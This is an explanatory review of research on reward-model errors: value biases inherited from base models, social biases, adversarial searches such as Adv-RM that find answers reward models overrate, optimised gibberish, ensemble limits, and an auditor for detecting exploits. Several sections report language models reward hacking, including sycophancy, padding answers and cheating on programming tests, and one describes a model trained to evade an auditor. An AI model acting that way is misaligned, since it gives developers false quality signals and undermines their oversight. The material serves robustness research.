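Part of the reason may be that positive words are more common than negative ones. With sentiment held constant, the effect remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but the number of models rose to eight for "worst". For "best", sentiment therefore accounts for most of the apparent preference for common words. Some of the drop could also come from lower statistical power, since the second analysis includes only words with a sentiment rating.

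The result for "worst" is harder to explain away, because common words tend to be positive and a positive word is a poor answer to that question. Christian and colleagues compare this result to the psychological mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they encounter often. They suggest that the base model's word probabilities influence the reward, and that this could contribute to the generic style of many chatbots.

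### Comparison with human rankings

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia, with pictures, and asks which they rank higher. By January 2025 it had collected 1,805,124 comparisons of 7,530 items from 12,515 users. The reward models scored every item as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

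Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. $\tau$ averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users, with a range of 0.22 to 0.39, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a typical model agreed with the users on about 65% of pairs and with another model on about 78%.

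| Item | Rank among users | Average rank among models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Some of these gaps are not errors. An average rank of 320 still puts the universe in the top 5%. A visitor asked to "rank" two things may choose the more important one, whereas "greatest" suggests something admirable. The users are also volunteers who do not represent the general population.

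The gap for the item "Black people" is too large to dismiss in this way. Users put it in the top 3%, while the models on average put it in the bottom eighth, which supports the view that low scores for names of groups are false negatives. Another clear oddity is that the Llama-based model that rated a blank answer so highly ranked "Sports bra" first among the 7,530 items.

The models' rankings also matched the users' slightly better for good things than for bad ones. Within the users' top 100 items $\tau$ was 0.19, and within their bottom 100 it was 0.08. This fits the skewed scores, but the evidence is weak, because two unrelated rankings of 100 items typically have a $\tau$ about 0.07 above or below zero. The Holocaust is a more telling example, because the users ranked it last and most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

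Other researchers have found social biases in reward models without scoring single tokens. Elle, in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured which opinions on controversial topics reward models favour and found that the models were poorly aligned with several demographic groups. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the race or gender mentioned in a prompt and had a newer reward model, based on the language model Qwen3, score the same full-length answer under both versions. The score was systematically higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

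That difference may do less harm than it seems, because raising all the scores for one prompt doesn't change which answer scores best. The paper's other finding affects training more directly. The reward model also scored answers higher when they were written for the version of the prompt it was scoring, so a language model tuned against it would earn reward for tailoring its answers to each group.

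### Longer answers

Christian and colleagues applied Greedy Coordinate Gradient to the small Gemma-based model to search among answers of several tokens. The search starts from a string such as a row of x's and only swaps tokens, so the answer's length stays fixed.

The highest-scoring three-token answer the search found for the greatest thing ever was "LIFE" with two asterisks (a mark for bold type) before it and a full stop after it, which scored 9.4. "Felicity", third among the single tokens, scored 4.5. Most of the tokens in the three-token answer are formatting and punctuation, so these probably account for much of the difference.

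For longer answers, the researchers dropped the request for one word and asked for the best thing ever. A search that started from a row of x's reached a score of 9.7 with a string that ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A search that started from sensible sentences about the question being subjective reached only 9.3. The second search therefore missed the maximum, and the first may have too. The lowest-scoring answers were strings of code, with scores down to −17.0.

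The longer answers repeat several patterns from the single-token answers. Code scores badly whether the question asks for the best or the worst, and answers that call the question subjective score well. "Jews" appears beside fragments of code in low-scoring answers to both "greatest" and "worst". The searches covered one reward model and a handful of starting strings, so they show only that these patterns are not limited to single tokens.

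The ungrammatical string is probably a false positive, since most people would prefer a fluent answer. To confirm that, researchers would have to check that the reward model scores a good fluent answer lower. They can also train a language model to write high-scoring answers, which makes it easier to keep the text readable.

### Values inherited from the base model

"Love" and "freedom" are both reasonable answers, so neither model makes an error by putting one above the other. But a reward model is meant to learn its preferences from its labellers, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer trained both models on the same comparisons. The labels therefore cannot explain why one model puts "love" first and the other "freedom".

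The 2025 results had already suggested that the base model influences a reward model's rankings. Two reward models gave more similar rankings if they shared a base model, but also if they were close together on the RewardBench leaderboard. These two explanations were difficult to separate because three of the four Gemma-based models were in the leaderboard's top five and all six Llama-based ones were between places 10 and 20.

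For the 2026 paper, the researchers used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. "Agency" covers words about individual goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and "communion" covers words about relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Ten reward models scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The researchers did not score whole vocabularies for this test because that would have taken almost 14 million evaluations for each Gemma-based model.

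On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as expected if the models differ in what they rate as good, not just in which words they favour. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they favoured agency only relative to Gemma-based models.

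The same leanings appear in the base models themselves, before any reward training. To measure them, the researchers treated the difference between two language models as a reward. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best possible tuned model $\pi$ and its starting model $\pi_0$ satisfy

$$\hat r(y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + c$$

where $c$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. One can therefore take any two language models and calculate the reward that would turn one into the other.

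The raw ratio is misleading for tokens that neither model would write. If one model gives a token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the other $10^{-9}$, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, larger than for almost any real word, so the researchers multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. This reduces the 6.9 to nearly zero, while a word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 scores 0.63.

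They then scored all 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share, to find the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. "Freedom" ranked first and "love" ranked second to last, above only the asterisks that mark bold type. "Freedom" also scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. The researchers had not picked out the two words before scoring the vocabulary, so their ranks are evidence that this contrast is among the largest differences between the two families.

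### How much labelling it takes to remove the difference

To see whether labels could remove these leanings, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. During training, scores for agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model, while scores for communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama-based model.

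In a separate set of runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap shrank with more data, but the two models came close together only at about 100,000 comparisons. A third model, based on Qwen 2.5, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based one at the largest amount of data.

The original "love" and "freedom" models still differ strikingly, even though their developer used more than 630,000 comparisons. The training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and may also preserve its leanings, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that this much data is ineffective.

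The base model's leaning probably persists because few comparisons involve a choice between love and freedom. Labellers mostly compare answers that differ in accuracy, tone or helpfulness, so training does little to change the leaning. If the members of an ensemble start from the same base model, they can all inherit the same leaning. Building them on different base models would at least reveal where their leanings differ.

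## Language models trained to find a reward model's errors

A search that swaps tokens to raise a reward model's score tends to produce strings that no language model would write. Errors in readable text matter more to developers because a language model can encounter them during ordinary tuning. Adv-RM, a method by Bukharin and colleagues, looks for such errors by training a language model to write answers that one reward model (the target) rates highly and a second reward model rates poorly. The method then adds these answers to the target's training data as examples of bad answers.

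A high score from the target was a poor guide to the target's errors. Bukharin and colleagues tuned a language model against the target alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The tuned model often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting. In tests that used a 70-billion-parameter gold model as the stand-in for true reward, fewer than 3% of the tuned model's answers were serious errors, which scored above average with the target and almost two standard deviations below average with the gold model. This is expected from the normal example, where the highest-rated candidate is overrated but still better than nearly all the others. A search for errors therefore needs a sign of low quality that doesn't come from the target.

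### How the search uses two reward models

Adv-RM trains the language model to maximise

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} \hat r_1 - \lambda\,\hat r_2 & \text{if } \hat r_1 > T \\ \hat r_1 - 25 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat r_1$ is the target's score and $\hat r_2$ is the second model's, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $T$ is the average score that the target gives the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$.

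The large $\lambda$ keeps the search from settling on good answers. Suppose the target gives one answer 5 and the second model gives it 1. Both scores are above average, so the models probably disagree only about how good the answer is. Another answer gets 1 from the target and −2 from the second model, so the target's score is more likely to be an error. With equal weights, the first answer would score 4 and the other 3. With $\lambda = 10$, the first scores −5 and the other 21.

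The threshold rules out answers that both models rate as bad. Without it, an answer with scores of −3 and −4 would get a reward of 37, although the target's low score is correct. In the gold-model tests, 93% of the full method's answers to the training prompts were serious errors. The share fell to 16% with equal weights and to zero without the threshold.

### Judgements by people and by language models

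Bukharin and colleagues then searched for errors in three leading reward models: Skywork (27 billion parameters), Llama-Nemotron (70 billion) and Nemotron (340 billion). Judges compared pairs of answers that the target had ranked, and the search succeeded if the judge reversed the target's ranking. Four people judged about 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged answers to 128 prompts.

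| Target | Tuned against the target only, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

With about 50 pairs, a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 94%. The human judgements still leave little doubt that the second reward model made the search far more effective.

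On two of the targets, the AI judges confirmed about the same share of errors as the people did. On Llama-Nemotron, however, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the errors, so a developer who relied on that judge would have thought the target fairly robust. Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, which counted a preference only if it stayed the same when the order of the pair was reversed. Bukharin and colleagues also point out that answers that fool the reward model may also fool an AI judge. That is plausible here, since the judge and the target both come from the Llama family.

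Each target had a different weakness. Skywork gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron could reward nonsense in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B could reward answers without punctuation. Answers that got undeserved high scores from one Nemotron model did not get them from the other, so a developer can't rely on a list of errors from someone else's reward model.

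### Retraining on the errors

Adv-RM turns these answers into training pairs automatically. In each pair, the answer from the search is the rejected one and an answer from the starting model is the preferred one. The rejected answer must score above the threshold with the target, and the disagreement about it must be at least 1.96 standard deviations above what is usual for the starting model's answers. The preferred answer must score above average with the target, which is meant to exclude poor answers. The target ranks all these pairs the wrong way round, so a new reward model that begins to learn the same error incurs a large Bradley–Terry loss.

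Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch and searched it for errors again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Adding more pairs worsened the language models tuned on the new reward model, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

In experiments with real preference data, the repair let language models tuned on the new reward model keep improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary tuning. The judges were the two language models and a reward model, not people. In the gold-model experiments, the best score reached at any point in training rose only slightly. The repair would therefore add little for a developer who could see when quality peaks and stop there. It is worth more to developers who have no reliable measure of quality and might train for too long.

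Two rounds of Adv-RM also triple the computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on A100 graphics processors. The first 224 hours went to training a reward model and tuning a language model on it. Each round adds another 224 because it includes a full tuning run for the search and then the training of a new reward model.

The RewardBench score rose only slightly, from 83.3 with ordinary training to 84.0 with Adv-RM. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep, so the 0.7-point difference is weak evidence that ordinary accuracy improved. Adv-RM's main effect, longer stable training, hardly shows in RewardBench scores.

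### Labels that nobody checks

A person labels what the search finds in ReQueST, but in Adv-RM no person checks that a rejected answer is worse than the preferred one. The human test gives a rough estimate of how often the automatic label is wrong. For the two Nemotron models, people did not confirm 17% and 21% of the errors, either because they preferred the supposedly bad answer or because they saw no clear difference. If the training pairs were similar, about 200 of the 1,000 labels would be wrong or arbitrary. The retrained reward models were smaller, with 8 billion parameters, so the actual share could be higher or lower.

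The search also tends to collect answers that the second model underrates. Because $\lambda$ is so large, it mainly looks for the answers that the second model scores lowest, and the selection argument applies to them. Some of these answers may be good, in which case the target could be right to rate them highly, and retraining would teach it the second model's mistake. This need not happen often, since the lowest-rated candidate in the normal example still deserves a low rating, though a less extreme one.

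Bukharin and colleagues argue that their high success rate makes human labels unnecessary. But people measured that rate only once, on three other reward models, and it may fall in later rounds as the obvious errors disappear. At a minute per pair, a person could check all 1,000 pairs in about 17 hours. A random sample of 100 would be enough to estimate the share of correct labels to within about 8 percentage points, if that share is near 80%.

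### When disagreement signals an error

Adv-RM relies on disagreement between reward models, which often doesn't indicate an answer's quality. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same gold-model labels with different random seeds, then compared their disagreement with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 among ordinary answers from the starting model, so disagreement did not predict quality there. It was −0.70 among answers from Adv-RM's search, where the answers on which the models disagreed most were usually the worst.

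The direction of the disagreement probably explains much of this difference. Suppose the target gives two ordinary answers a score of 0, and the second model gives them 1 and −1. The disagreement is the same size, but the first answer is probably better. Over many ordinary answers, these cases cancel out. The search pushes the second model's score far below the target's, so more disagreement means a lower score from the second model. If true reward and the two models' errors are independent, normal and equally variable, then among answers with the same target score, the second model's score has a correlation of 0.58 with true reward. If the second model's score is always the lower one, disagreement therefore has a correlation of −0.58 with true reward, which is not far from the measured −0.70.

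Developers have also subtracted disagreement from the reward as a penalty during tuning. The penalty applies to every answer, but most answers are ordinary, and disagreement about them is uninformative. The penalty therefore adds noise to the reward and can discourage good answers on which the models happen to differ. A search for errors can discard the ordinary answers and keep only the extreme cases, where disagreement is informative.

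Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give another reason to expect little from the penalty. Suppose $J$ reward models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, and none has a general tendency to score higher or lower than the others. Averaging their scores leaves an error with variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

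while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their average, is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The error variance that remains in the average and the variance reflected in the models' disagreement add up to $\sigma^2$. With four models and a correlation of 0.5, the average retains 62.5% of the error variance, and disagreement reflects the other 37.5%. Disagreement thus measures the part of the error that averaging has already removed. Adv-RM makes better use of disagreement because it targets a single reward model, whose individual errors remain in the score.

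By the same formula, adding models to an ensemble helps only up to a limit. At a correlation of 0.5, four models reduce the error variance as much as 1.6 independent ones would, and even an unlimited number do no better than two. Afrin and Shihab found that panels of four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they used another reward model as a stand-in for true reward, and noise in the stand-in is indistinguishable from an error that all four share.

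### Errors that all the models share

If two reward models both overrate answers that agree with the user, their scores differ little on such answers, so Adv-RM's search isn't directed toward them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can overcome it. Suppose every model in an ensemble overrates such answers by 2 points. The scores would be the same if the answers deserved those 2 points, so only outside evidence, such as a person's label or an answer key, can distinguish the two cases.

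A 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Afrin and Shihab, found that an ensemble of reward models works better if its members already differ before reward training, although all of them still shared some errors. This fits the finding that reward models inherit leanings from their base models. In Adv-RM's gold-model tests, the two reward models had the same base model and labels, and differed only in the order of the training data.

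*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a more varied ensemble on school-level mathematics problems with an answer key. The reward was the average verdict of four language models from different developers, one of which was the model in training. The share of correct answers rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator. The four models had too much in common to prevent this, although including the model in training may have made the ensemble easier to exploit.

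In a small test, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the average of the five scores gave a correct answer for 12 problems, and adding a penalty for disagreement between the models gave one for 13. Using all five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by about 3 percentage points. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could not have detected a modest advantage for any of the methods.

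*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also points to evidence that language models exploit superficial features that every reward model in an ensemble rewards. Its method leaves the reward model as it is and changes how the language model learns from the scores, which avoids training several reward models.

### Gibberish that scores above GPT-5

A reward model can do well on benchmarks and still be easy to exploit. In the most extreme example so far, Zhang and colleagues found optimised gibberish that scored an average of 43.8 on the top model of RewardBench 2, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers. Another version of their search produced gibberish that averaged 33.6, and 97.6% of those responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

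A second reward model, built on Qwen3 instead of Llama, had the same problem. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 8.1 and the two kinds of gibberish averages of 16.9 and 14.8. The two reward models use different scales, so the smaller gap does not show that the second is safer.

RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model scores a good answer above three worse ones. The answers are ordinary text, so the result is almost no evidence of how the model scores other kinds of text. Adding random strings to the benchmark would not have revealed the problem either. The 800 random strings scored −3.4 on average and none beat GPT-5's answer, so a tester could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.4% of random strings do. The model handles typical nonsense well, but the tester might wrongly conclude that it also handles the nonsense an optimiser finds.

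A KL penalty or a simple check for readable text would stop most of this gibberish, so it is less dangerous in practice than an error such as missing punctuation. The gibberish also differs greatly from the readable answers that Adv-RM retrains on. Zhang and colleagues did not test any repair against it, but they suggest training on it as future work.

More realistic tests also find large gaps. *HARVE* (2026) paired good answers with altered versions that exploit known weaknesses of reward models, and tested eight open reward models on the pairs. Each model preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but several did worse than chance on particular kinds of alteration. One model with 3 billion parameters preferred the good answer in only 21% of the pairs that tested "hedge stripping", the removal of cautious wording. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse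 than several smaller ones in most categories. To repair a model with less compute than retraining, *HARVE* proposes editing the final part of the network, which turns its internal features into a score.

### Tests of repaired reward models against other searches

Bukharin and colleagues showed that their search fails after two rounds of retraining. This is a limited test, because the same kind of search had produced the new training data. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) note that Bukharin and colleagues did not try standard attacks on the models repaired with Adv-RM. Tamber and colleagues did not include Adv-RM in their experiments, but they measured whether training against one kind of manipulation protects a reward model against others.

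They edited rejected answers to 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 step by step until the reward model scored them above the preferred answer, stopping after 512 steps if it never did. They also inserted unrelated sentences into good answers and counted how often this raised the score. The table compares an ordinary reward model of 3 billion parameters with one they trained against several kinds of manipulation at once. The average number of steps counts each failed attempt as 512.

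| Manipulation | Success, ordinary model | Success, repaired model | Average steps, ordinary | Average steps, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits, such as misspelt or repeated words | 93% | 63% | 98 | 276 |
| Token swaps that follow the gradient | 95% | 65% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by a language model | 99% | 97% | 49 | 83 |
| An unrelated sentence in a good answer | 2.3% | 0.03% | | |

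The repair made every manipulation harder, but plausible word swaps still succeeded almost every time. The training data did not include these swaps, so the repair protected against them only weakly. Training on one kind of manipulation at a time gave similarly uneven results. A model trained only on gradient-based swaps resisted simple edits much better than before, but plausible swaps still succeeded in 97% of cases. The search had a large budget, with up to 256 candidates per step, so these success rates are higher than a weaker search would achieve. Regardless of the budget, the increase in the number of steps the search needed shows that the repair had some effect.

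Average accuracy on two benchmarks again barely changed, going from 63.3% to 62.9%. But with the stronger of two KL penalties, an AI judge preferred the language model tuned on the repaired reward model in 46% of comparisons and the one tuned on the ordinary reward model in 40%. A version trained more intensively against manipulation predicted held-out preferences less accurately than the ordinary reward model, yet the judge also preferred the language models tuned on it. A reward model that is less accurate on ordinary pairs can therefore be the better one to train a language model on.

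### Searching for both kinds of error

Adv-RM looks only for false positives. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) search in both directions, as ReQueST does. To find false negatives, a language model tuned to give good answers proposes likely next tokens, and the search picks the ones that lower the reward model's score. To find false positives, a language model trained on reversed preferences proposes the tokens, and the search picks the ones that raise the score. An answer counts as good or bad depending on which language model wrote it.

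Random edits and rewriting based on a list of relevant attributes could also produce bad answers with high scores. But these methods largely failed to produce good answers with low scores, which suggests that these false negatives are hard to find without using the reward model in the search.

Pathmanathan and Huang retrained their reward models with 10% more pairs, built from these errors. The retrained models handled padding, repetition and misspelling better on average, but capitalised words slightly worse. On ordinary test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to 3 and 9 pairs and could be due to chance. The procedure itself labelled the new pairs, though GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 assessed how often the labels were right. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label the answers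 in a further round. They do not claim that the retrained models resist every kind of rewording.

### An outside test of Adv-RM

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether Adv-RM prevents three kinds of bad behaviour. They measured how often a tuned language model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed (sycophancy), how long its answers were, and how often it cheated on programming tasks by exploiting the tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

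| Training | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34% | 142 | 4% |
| Tuned on an ordinary reward model | 68% | 341 | 57% |
| Tuned on the average of an ensemble | 50% | 219 | 41% |
| Tuned after Adv-RM | 48% | 198 | 36% |
| Tuned after retraining on errors from their own search | 43% | 184 | 32% |
| Tuned with their auditor | 36% | 157 | 18% |

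Adv-RM removed about 60% of the increase in sycophancy and 39% of the increase in cheating, only slightly better than a plain average of several reward models. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining problems to errors that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same data. This fits the theory, and their own search, which does not rely on a second reward model, led to a better repair. However, they ran Adv-RM only as a comparison for their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully.

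Their method trains a small network, the auditor, to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activity. At the same time, a language model learns to write answers that score highly and that the auditor mistakes for genuine ones. During the later tuning, the method multiplies the reward by the auditor's estimate of how likely the answer is to be genuine. On a test set of high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so its score could not separate them. The auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21 respectively. For sycophancy and length, the method squares the auditor's output, so a typical exploit, rated 0.21, keeps about 4% of its reward.

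Beigi and colleagues call retraining a one-time fix that a language model can eventually get around, and contrast it with the auditor's continuous checks. The contrast is weaker than it sounds because, although the auditor checks every answer, its parameters stay fixed while the language model is tuned. With longer training, the language model could find errors in the auditor too. Beigi and colleagues expect the auditor to hold up because it was trained against a language model that was trained to evade it. They accept that it may miss failures caused by faults in the preference data.
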